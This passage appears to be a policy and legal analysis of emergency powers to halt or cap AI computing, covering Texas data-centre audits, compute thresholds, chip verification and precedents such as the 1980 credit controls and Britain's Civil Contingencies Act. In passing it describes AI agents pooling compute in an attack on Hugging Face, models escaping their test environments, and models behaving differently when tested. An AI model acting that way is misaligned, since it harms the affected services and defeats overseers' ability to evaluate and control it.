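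Abbott's reasons concerned the grid. ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the highest demand it had ever recorded, and data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the requested demand. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* reports that Abbott also cited the fact that some data centres had not answered a commission survey on their power and water use. ERCOT delayed its connection reviews after the directive.

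Senate Bill 6 gives the audit a reasonable legal basis. A grid operator cannot plan for five times its record demand without knowing which projects are real, and checking them serves the aims of keeping the grid reliable and avoiding unneeded power lines. Argus Media's *Texas halts data center approvals* (2026) reports that regulators must also collect information on tax incentives and ownership, which is harder to connect to those aims. The pause also delayed companies whether or not they had answered the survey.

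The governor's authority to order the pause himself is less clear. He had sent the state's child-welfare agency a letter telling it to investigate certain medical treatments for transgender children as abuse. In *In re Abbott* (2022), the Texas Supreme Court found that he had no authority to give that agency a binding directive. The governor appoints the utility commissioners, but a developer could argue that the legislature gave the power over grid connections to them, not to him. The commission could answer by adopting the pause as its own decision under Senate Bill 6.

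The Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies, so a developer challenging a state's delay could not rely on *Norton*, the six factors or the wind ruling. In Texas, it would normally have to show that an official had exceeded the law or failed to perform a duty that left no room for discretion. It might also argue that a pause on every data centre is a general rule, which a state agency can usually adopt only after public notice and comment. Suing ERCOT for the cost of the delay would be harder still, because the Texas Supreme Court held in 2023 that ERCOT has the state's immunity from lawsuits.

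The legislature could remove much of this doubt by passing a statute that explicitly authorises a pause and sets how long it may last. It meets in January 2027, when the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects the commission to ask for wider powers over data centres.

### Moratoria with an end date

California already has such a statute for cities and counties. A local council may block a type of building while it considers new planning rules, but only by a four-fifths vote and after finding a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The ban lasts 45 days and can be extended twice, up to a total of two years. A council worried about water or noise could use this power against new data centres, but it would struggle to show that a model trained there threatened its residents in particular.

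A moratorium of that length does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered 32 months of bans on building around Lake Tahoe and refused to treat every temporary ban as a taking of property. But it suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of moratoriums lasting more than a year.

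### Four questions about a halt

Suppose a president who fears another attack like the one on Hugging Face tells the Army Corps of Engineers to stop deciding on wetlands permits for data centres until a panel has studied the dangers of AI. A court would first ask whether the Corps has a duty to decide, and it does, because the Administrative Procedure Act counts a permit as a licence and requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time.

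Whether a delay is unlawful depends partly on whether there is a deadline. The Clean Water Act gives the Army Corps of Engineers 15 days to publish notice of a complete application. The Corps' regulations generally call for a decision within 60 days, with exceptions for cases that need more study. A three-month delay might fall within those exceptions, but a two-year delay for every data centre would be very hard to explain.

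The court would then consider whether the statute allows the president's reason. The Clean Water Act is about damage to water, but the Corps also weighs the public interest. A government lawyer would say that this includes protection from dangerous AI. The developer would have the better argument if it replied that the danger has nothing to do with the wetland, because the developer could run the same model in a building on dry land.

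Finally, the government's case would be stronger if the halt had an end date, such as a limit of 60 days. "Until the panel finishes" does not count as one, as the wind agencies found. Even with an end date, a halt would still be unlawful if it were imposed for a reason the statute does not allow.

As with the NSF's computer, Congress could change these answers by authorising a 90-day suspension after an AI system escapes control. The Corps could then lawfully wait, but its duty to decide would resume on day 91.

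## What should a ceiling count, and how should it change?

A law that caps AI computing has to name a unit, such as dollars or operations. A dollar limit allows more computing as chips get cheaper, and a limit on operations allows more capable models as researchers find more efficient ways to train them. Officials therefore need legal authority to change the limit, as well as a way to check that companies comply.

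### From operations to dollars

The earlier figure of 28 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations applies only if the chips never sit idle. At a more realistic 40 per cent use, a chip capable of 10^15 operations a second averages 4 × 10^14. The run then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

At the same price and rate of use, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, it buys about 1.4 × 10^26. The $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act could therefore buy fewer or more operations than the FRONTIER Act's threshold, depending on rental prices.

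Neither figure is large for a leading developer. *Our latest work*, a page from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company spends $139 million in about 31 hours. The total covers more than training, but it shows that a run of 10^26 operations is no longer a major expense for such a company.

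### Six things a law could count

A developer can estimate the number of training operations before a run starts, and whoever supplies the chips can roughly check it afterwards. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a limit on training operations: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or making up for a smaller training run with heavy inference.

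The main attraction of a limit in dollars is that auditors are used to checking money. A company could try to shrink the figure by renting chips from its own affiliate at a low price. The AI Kill Switch Act prevents this by using a standard cloud price, but the bill does not say which date's price applies. A system that took 60 million chip-hours would cost $120 million at $2 an hour and $90 million at $1.50, so a fall in prices could take the same system out of the law's coverage.

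A limit on how many chips a company holds takes effect before training starts, and inspectors can compare the company's register with the manufacturer's sales records. But the same number of chips provides more computing power as chips get faster, which is why the AI Diffusion Rule added up processing performance instead. Even a limit on total performance does not restrict how many models a company trains on its chips, and the company can still rent chips that it is not allowed to own.

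Electricity is easy to meter. If each chip draws about 1.25 kilowatts with its share of the server, 69 million chip-hours use about 87 gigawatt-hours before cooling. But newer chips perform more operations for the same power, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows more computing over time. A company with its own generators may also not appear in a utility's records. Metering also can't distinguish AI from other uses of power, such as cryptocurrency mining. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and some draw as much power as a very large AI data centre.

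Inference compute mattered most in the attack on Hugging Face in July, and it is hard to cap. A lifetime total makes little sense for a model that answers questions all day, so a limit would normally apply to operations per second, which the operator of the chips could log. A limit on each agent would have done little in July, because the agents pooled their computing power across test runs. A limit on a whole data centre would also slow its ordinary customers. The law would have to define which copies of a model, working together, count as one system.

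Measured capability, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers, is the closest of these to what legislators fear. Evaluators can't test for it until a model is at least partly trained, though they could test saved versions during a training run and stop the run if a result exceeded a set limit. The results depend on how hard evaluators try to draw the ability out, and they can mislead if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. A company facing a shutdown would probably dispute how the tests were done in court.

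### Which operations belong in the total?

Even a limit set in operations leaves room for argument, because developers usually build a model in several stages. They first pre-train it on a very large dataset, then improve it through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives a score. They may also train it on text generated by a larger model.

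Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, partly because post-training then typically used about 1 per cent as much compute. Companies other than the developer also repeated post-training so often on the same model that a running total seemed impractical. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, the count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

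Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would count even more. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he counts every computation that could have affected the final model, including the training of any larger model that supplied its data. He leaves out trial runs that people examined and discarded.

These rules can produce very different totals. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, adds 10^25 in reinforcement learning, and uses data from a larger model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. Heim and Koessler would count 8 × 10^25. Under the FRONTIER Act, which includes later substantial modification, the total would apparently be 9 × 10^25. Aguirre would count at least 3.9 × 10^26, the only one of the three totals above 10^26. His rule blocks the easiest way around a cap, but an inspector would have to know the history of every model that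 contributed data.

The size of the numbers also matters, because many chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A statute that refers only to "operations" would leave the agency to decide how to account for number size.

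### The case for training compute, and what has weakened it

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for thresholds based on training compute. Their central evidence was scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as developers train it with more compute. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them, and more people come to rely on them. Compute is also easy to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training a model. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies.

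However, they defended compute as a first filter. In their view, crossing a threshold should trigger notification, testing and perhaps temporary precautions, and the test results should then determine what the company must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is firmer, advising regulators not to base high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is.

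A hard cap stops a model because of its size before anyone has tested it, which both papers warn against. The best reply is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) say they would rather limit capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will do until someone trains it. These arguments together support a cap that officials can lift for a particular model once tests show it to be safe. Heim and Koessler allow for precautions of that kind.

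The link between training compute and capability has also weakened since 2024. Reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer, gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning and extra inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that heavy inference could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as models above it. At the time, many techniques stopped helping after a certain amount of inference, which limited this effect.

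Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would cover many more developers, and regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, because the company had put more effort into post-training. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, a cap on training compute set between the two amounts would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the stronger model.

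Training compute is still worth counting, because a developer that already uses the best methods will usually get a better model from a larger run. But the number of operations used in training is now a weaker guide to what a model can do, which strengthens the case for a separate limit on inference.

### How quickly would a cap have to fall?

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today would take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. To keep that model out of reach, a cap would have to fall to a third of its starting level after one year and a ninth after two. Under a fixed cap, the "effective compute" allowed (compute adjusted for better methods) would grow ninefold over those two years.

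Tripling is a common estimate, but researchers disagree widely. The table shows how each rate would change a cap of 10^26 operations over two years. The last column gives the cost of a run at the new cap, assuming chips are used at 40 per cent of capacity and cost $2 an hour each.

| Source of estimate | Yearly gain | Cap after two years | Cost of a run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 3.9 × 10^25 | $54 million |
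| Study of 231 language models | 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| Epoch AI, high case | 10 times | 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds training data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers improve.

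A study of 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains of between 1.8 and 6.3 times. Epoch AI's own account, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, cautions that the study covers pre-training and omits gains from post-training.

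*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures inference instead. It tracks how quickly the price of achieving a fixed test score falls for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then removes the part of the decline that comes from cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement is a factor of about 3 a year. This is close to the pre-training estimate, but it does not prove that training improved at the same rate.

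The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed halves about every two months. The overall figure is an average based on the author's subjective weights. It also describes catching up with a level already reached, which is easier because the newcomer can learn from the leader's methods and outputs. Part of the gain might disappear under Aguirre's accounting, which would add the larger model's training compute to the newcomer's total.

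Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may explain most of the gains.

A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If such gains depend on ever larger runs, holding runs at a fixed size would reduce the gains, and a cap that kept falling at the historical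 rate would become stricter than intended.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A legislature therefore cannot be confident that the rate it writes into a statute is the right one.

### The numbers in existing proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them include numerical caps: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's book, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button".

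| Proposal | Training banned above | Supervision or licence above | Ban on faster computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | None |
| Pause button | 10^25 | None given | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 a second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 a second |

The loosest ban would allow runs a thousand times larger than the strictest would. Under the earlier assumptions, a run at the MIRI limit would cost about $1.4 million, and one at Aguirre's limit about $1.4 billion.

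The gap reflects different aims. MIRI wants to stop general AI from becoming any more capable, so it chose a level that existing models had already passed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. The draft would not withdraw those models, but it would forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

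MIRI also wants every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s kept in a monitored building. Anyone could still own a small cluster, but using it to break the ban would be very slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

Besides setting numerical limits, the draft would prohibit research into better training methods, because MIRI expects that efficiency gains would otherwise make any fixed threshold ineffective. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, notes elsewhere that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. A ban on research would face objections that a limit on chips does not, including under the First Amendment.

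Aguirre has the narrower aim of preventing superintelligence while leaving room for a large AI industry, so his cap of 10^27 operations is higher than the total used in most past training runs. He would also limit any running system to 10^20 operations a second, about the full output of 100,000 H100s. This second limit would restrict inference, but it is so high that a swarm could do a great deal of harm with far fewer chips than it allows.

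Scher and colleagues describe both numbers as guesses and say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

### Three ways to move the number

Congress could write a schedule into the statute, for example by cutting the cap to a third every year. Companies could plan for the cuts, and because no official would choose the level, the schedule would satisfy even the strict view of delegation in Justice Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent. But Congress might pick the wrong rate. After two years, the cap would be about 3.5 times too strict if efficiency had improved by 1.6 times a year, and about 11 times too loose if it had improved tenfold a year.

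A schedule could instead follow the industry. Heim and Koessler mention tying a threshold to the largest model in existence, or to a tenth of its size. That works for a reporting rule, which should always cover the leaders, but not for a cap meant to slow them, because each record-breaking run would raise the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest runs grows about fivefold a year.

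Under an annual rule, an agency reviews the evidence and sets a new figure each year. The AI Kill Switch Act requires yearly updates to its definitions, and the European Commission may amend its threshold by delegated act. Unlike a fixed schedule, an agency can respond to a sudden breakthrough, but rulemaking is slow. If efficiency triples each year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap grows by nearly 10 per cent a month, so a rule that takes effect a year late initially allows three times as much effective compute as intended.

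Congress could also let an agency move the threshold in only one direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, which would protect small developers from an agency that keeps widening its reach. But if efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall outside the emergency power until Congress changed the law.

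A power only to lower the threshold would also be flawed, because the threshold might need to rise. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for this. Testing may show that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more universities and start-ups, which raises costs for them and for the regulator. Efficiency gains are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, since they make smaller runs more dangerous, but also a reason to raise it, since more people can afford those runs.

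Both treaty proposals allow limits to be raised or lowered. The international agency Aguirre proposes could lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

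The most workable choice for a domestic statute is probably a schedule that an agency may adjust within limits. Congress might cut the cap each year to a third of its previous level by default, and let the agency choose any fraction between a half and a tenth if it publishes its evidence. That range would cover most of the estimates in the table, though not MIRI's, and companies would know the steepest possible cut in advance.

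### Checking what the chips did

The simplest check is to require a developer to report how many operations it plans to use, and later how many it used, with penalties for lying. A regulator could compare these reports with payroll, electricity bills and what employees say, but would mostly rely on the developer's own logs.

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's records are a second source. The provider knows who the customer is and how many chip-hours the customer bought, and does not need to see the model or its data. But chip-hours set only an upper limit on operations. The 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example would yield 10^26 operations at 40 per cent use and 2.5 × 10^26 at full use, so a regulator would also need records of how heavily the chips were used. A developer could also split a run among several providers, which a regulator would notice only by combining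 their records. Laboratories with their own data centres have no outside provider, and Aguirre would require whoever controls the chips to report the total.

Chips can also help prove where they are. In the method Aguirre describes, a chip uses a secret key to sign its reply to a message from a known station. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several stations can narrow the location. The method helps catch smuggled chips, but it does not show whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

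Inspectors could also check the work itself by measuring a building's power use and network traffic, or by rerunning part of a declared training job to see whether it gives the same result. Chips could require a new licence after a set number of operations, which would let a regulator enforce a cap directly. Aguirre says current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Koopmanschap and Barten consider many of the details unfinished, but note that inspectors who know where the chips are can always cut the power.

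Much less is in use today. Companies tell the European Commission themselves when a model passes its threshold, and the federal reporting duty in the United States ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can estimate a chip's location, but installing it was optional. The best public picture of who has AI chips comes from outside government. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent.

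A lower cap is easier to break in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. They rely on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger site, which satellites could usually find. But a hidden site with 1,000 of the chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in 29 days.

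Hidden sites are mainly a problem for treaties between rivals. A statute that applied to a few well-known American laboratories could rely on subpoenas, inspections and employees who report violations. The harder task would be learning what the laboratories' known chips were computing. Enforcing the statute would become more like enforcing a treaty as the cap fell, because at $15 million a run, let alone $39,000, far more organisations could afford to exceed it.

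## Which conditions keep an emergency power limited?

An emergency power lets an official act before the ordinary procedure is complete, so a legislature has to set the power's limits in advance. The statute needs to specify what triggers an order, how much proof the official must have, and how severe the order may be. It also needs to specify how long an order lasts, who can renew or overturn it, and what ends it.

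Lawmakers have faced these choices before, in laws on bank credit, foreign threats, civil disasters and refrigerant gases. None of those subjects is very close to AI, but the statutes show which limits worked.

### The trigger

The Credit Control Act of 1969 gave the US president power over nearly all private lending. He could authorise the Federal Reserve to "regulate and control any or all extensions of credit" if he determined that this was "necessary or appropriate" to control inflation caused by excessive credit. Time magazine counted eleven specified forms of control, including an outright ban on lending.

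*Credit Controls*, Schreft's 1990 history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes how two House members attached the credit power to a bill on savings accounts that Congress had to pass within days. Congress held no hearings. President Nixon wanted the rest of the bill and signed it, though he called the credit power "unnecessary and undesirable".

No president used the power until 14 March 1980, when inflation was very high and Jimmy Carter was running for re-election. Carter said that consumers had borrowed too much. But four days earlier the Federal Reserve had reported that instalment credit, the main kind of consumer borrowing, grew at an annual rate of only 5.3 per cent in January. Total bank lending was growing at nearly 18 per cent, so Carter could reasonably find that credit as a whole was excessive. However, businesses accounted for most of that growth, and Schreft concludes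 from internal memos that Carter's advisers favoured consumer controls for political reasons.

The Act allowed this because it did not require the president to show that the credit he restricted was causing the inflation. The Justice Department opinion *The President's Authority to Regulate Extensions of Credit* (1980), issued the day before, found the planned order within his authority.

A compute statute with the same gap would let an official find that AI in general was dangerous and then restrict whichever developer was easiest to restrict. The required finding should therefore connect the danger to the particular model or activity, as the FRONTIER Act does. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act's trigger may be too narrow because of its exclusion for testing.

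### What the 1980 controls did

The Federal Reserve announced six measures on the day Carter acted:

- It asked banks and finance companies to keep their loan growth for the year between 6 and 9 per cent.
- Lenders had to deposit 15 per cent of any increase in certain consumer credit, mainly credit cards and unsecured loans.
- Large member banks had to hold reserves of 10 per cent, up from 8, against increases in certain borrowed funds.
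- Banks outside the Federal Reserve System had to make a 10 per cent deposit against the same kind of increase.
- Money market funds had to deposit 15 per cent of any growth in their assets.
- Large banks that often borrowed from the Federal Reserve had to pay a surcharge of 3 percentage points.

The reserve increase for member banks and the surcharge did not need the Credit Control Act. The deposits earned no interest, so they made new lending more expensive. If a lender paid 18 per cent for its funds, setting aside $15 for each extra $100 of credit cost it $2.70 a year.

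Officials expected a mild effect. The consumer rule covered $184 billion of credit, less than 5 per cent of all credit in the economy. But retail sales fell at the fastest rate in 29 years, and instalment credit shrank at a record annual rate of 13 per cent in May. Unemployment rose by 1.6 percentage points in two months, to 7.8 per cent.

The recession had begun in January, so the controls did not cause all of this. Schreft's best evidence that they made it worse is that falling consumption accounted for 79 per cent of the shortfall in national output, compared with an average of 35 per cent in post-war recessions. Using a simulation, the forecasting firm Data Resources estimated a long-run loss of $23 billion in output and found no reduction in inflation. That estimate depends on the firm's model, but the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Frederick Schultz, also admitted that the Board had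 misjudged the psychological effect on borrowers and lenders.

A compute order is unlikely to cause a similar panic, because it would go to a few laboratories with good lawyers, while the credit rules affected almost every household. The forecasting error is still a warning, because the Federal Reserve made it despite having decades of data on credit, and no agency has comparable data on compute.

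### How much proof?

Carter's officials also relied on old figures. In early March the latest data on new-home sales showed a rise in January, but sales had slipped in February and were about to plunge. Evidence about an AI model can go out of date just as quickly, because a laboratory may have retrained or repaired the model since the test. An official should have to give the date of the evidence and test the model again before renewing an order.

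The right standard of proof depends partly on the size of the harm. Suppose a 90-day halt idles 100,000 chips that rent for two dollars an hour, at a cost of $432 million. If the halt would certainly prevent a $1 billion accident, it is worth imposing only when the accident is at least 43 per cent likely without the halt. For a $100 billion accident, the threshold falls to 0.43 per cent. A rule requiring the official to show that a disaster is more likely than not would therefore block some worthwhile orders.

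But the same arithmetic would let an official justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. A statute can reduce that risk by requiring stronger proof of facts than of forecasts. The official might have to show that a model probably escaped its controls, or can break into a power company's network, but give only reasonable grounds for expecting serious harm. The standard can also rise with the length of the order, so that suspicion is enough for a halt of a few days but not for one of three months.

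### The mildest measure that works

Under the 1980 credit controls, lending fell even among small lenders and for home and car purchases, which the rules exempted. Lenders also chose how to comply. The simplest temporary steps were to stop taking card applications and to cut credit limits, but many card issuers instead introduced annual fees or changed how they calculated charges, and kept the stricter terms after the controls ended.

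An order to use 20 per cent less compute would let a laboratory choose what to cut, and it might cut safety testing to protect its most profitable training run. An order that names the activity to stop, such as one training run or the use of a model as an unsupervised coding agent, is milder and harder to use for another purpose.

The statute could also require the official to explain why the next milder step would fail. For a model that has escaped its test environment, the steps, from mildest to most severe, might be cutting its internet access, limiting the number of copies, pausing all use, and shutting down the data centre. Working through them one at a time could waste hours while agents spread, so the statute could let the official skip steps and explain the decision within a day or two.

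### Annual renewal without a vote

Carter's credit order had no end date, yet he ended it after 111 days. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed some for decades.

Congress passed that Act because outdated emergencies were still in effect. Little, writing for History.com, reports that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the new law required public notice, made emergencies expire after one year by default and gave Congress a way to end them. The president only has to publish a notice to renew one.

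Fortune (2019) counted 31 emergencies in force in January 2019, out of 58 declared since 1979. The Preamble's later figure of 48 must also mean emergencies in force, since 58 had already been declared by 2019. The oldest, on Iranian government property, dates from 14 November 1979. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that the president last renewed it in November 2025. Presidents were still renewing nine of the 33 earliest emergencies on that list in June 2026, all nine more than 24 years old.

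One of the nine shows how an emergency can outlast its purpose. President George W. Bush declared it in August 2001 to keep export controls in force after the statute authorizing them expired. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, but the president renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

In 2019 Congress passed a joint resolution to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed it and the House failed to override him. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Congress and the courts must do more to limit emergency powers. The law does not define an emergency, as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* notes, although declaring one can make about 150 powers available.

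The credit controls ended quickly because the harm they did was obvious and an election was near. Most of the old emergencies are used to freeze the property of foreign governments, criminals or terrorists, so few voters notice a renewal. A compute order would fall between the two, because the restricted company would fight it but its competitors might be happy for it to continue. An annual deadline would therefore be a weak limit on a compute order if an official could renew the order with a routine notice.

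### Parliamentary approval within seven days

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act* (2004) gives ministers much broader powers than either American statute, for a much shorter time. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, they can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including seizing property, banning activities and setting aside other laws. The regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, create offences with prison terms above three months, or amend the Human Rights Act.

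An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and the need for new regulations must be urgent. Ministers can establish that the regulations are necessary by showing that existing law would be too slow or might not work well enough. They must also state in writing what the emergency is and that the regulations are proportionate to it.

The regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. If the Commons or the Lords is on a break, it must be recalled within five days. The two Houses can also amend or end the regulations.

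Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones run out, and the Act sets no limit on how often. In a committee debate (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 25*, 2003), one speaker pointed out that a government with a majority would normally expect to win approval. The speaker wanted to require ministers to seek a new Act of Parliament after the initial period.

The Act arguably already lets ministers limit computing, because its definition of human welfare covers supplies of energy and money and systems of communication. If uncontrolled AI agents were attacking the power grid, ministers could ban certain training runs or make a data centre run at half capacity for 30 days. They would still lack the off switches and drills that Alex Sobel proposed.

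The British safeguards are largely untested, because no government appears to have used the emergency powers they limit. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes these powers as a last resort. During the Covid pandemic, ministers relied instead on a new statute and on public-health law, which gave Parliament four weeks to approve urgent rules rather than the one week allowed under the 2004 Act. If a tightly limited power exists beside a looser one, officials will tend to use the looser one. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to prevent this.

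Congress could adopt the approval rule, but it could not give itself the power to cancel an order by resolution alone. Suppose a statute ends every compute order after 30 days unless Congress extends it by law. If 55 senators oppose an extension, the order ends. Under the National Emergencies Act, the same 55 senators would need 12 more to override a veto of a resolution ending the emergency. But under the approval rule, a filibuster could block an extension that 59 senators support. The statute should guarantee a prompt vote by simple majority to prevent this, although a later Senate could change that procedure.

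### A schedule written by Congress

Congress can also set a limit years ahead and leave an agency to divide it up. It did this in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which cuts the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as powerfully as carbon dioxide.

| Years | HFCs allowed, as a share of the baseline |
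|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90 per cent |
| 2024–2028 | 60 per cent |
| 2029–2033 | 30 per cent |
| 2034–2035 | 20 per cent |
| From 2036 | 15 per cent |

The baseline is average use in 2011–2013, plus small percentages of the 1989 levels of two older types of refrigerant. Nobody may produce or import HFCs without allowances from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and companies can trade the allowances.

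The EPA allocates most of the allowances by market share. It averages each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and divides that average by the total for all companies. If the baseline is 100 units, there are 60 to share out in 2024. A company whose average was 6, out of a total of 120, has a 5 per cent share and receives allowances for 3 units.

A refrigerant company called Choice objected that Congress had never said who should get the allowances. In its Supreme Court petition, Choice argued that the Act gives the EPA "exactly zero direction", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*. The D.C. Circuit had rejected this argument on 1 August 2025 in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge Florence Pan (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel that Congress had modelled the Act on earlier programmes for other refrigerants.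 She reasoned that the EPA had enough guidance because it had divided the allowances in those programmes by market share. She also treated the division of a capped total as a technical matter on which Congress needs to give little direction.

Choice replied that the court had supplied guidance that Congress left out. That criticism is fair, because the Act never mentions market share as the rule. But the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court refused to take it on 22 June 2026, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

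A compute schedule in this form would need a written rule for dividing the total, because a court could not infer one from an earlier compute programme; none exists. It would also need explicit powers to inspect and track. In a different case under the same Act, a court struck down EPA compliance measures that had no basis in the statute, according to a Midpage summary.

The comparison with refrigerants fails most clearly on trading. A tonne of a given HFC warms the climate equally whoever produces it, so companies can trade allowances without adding to the damage. With AI, much of the danger may come from the largest single training run. A laboratory that bought its competitors' allowances could train a bigger model than any before it while total compute stayed under the cap. A tradable system would therefore also need to limit the compute used in each run.

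The pace also differs, because compute for the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A cap at 90 per cent of last year's level would allow only 18 per cent of what that trend would produce.

### Review by a court

Choice filed its case in September 2023 and lost almost two years later. That delay was tolerable for a rule that runs until 2028, but most emergency orders would expire long before a judgment.

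The credit controls ended before any court had ruled on their most doubtful part, the compulsory deposit for money market funds. Representative Henry Reuss, a sponsor of the 1969 Act, argued that moving savings into these funds was not an "extension of credit". The funds' trade association claimed that the deposit was a tax, which only Congress could impose. It considered suing but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting the government's programme. The tax argument would be stronger today, after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling.

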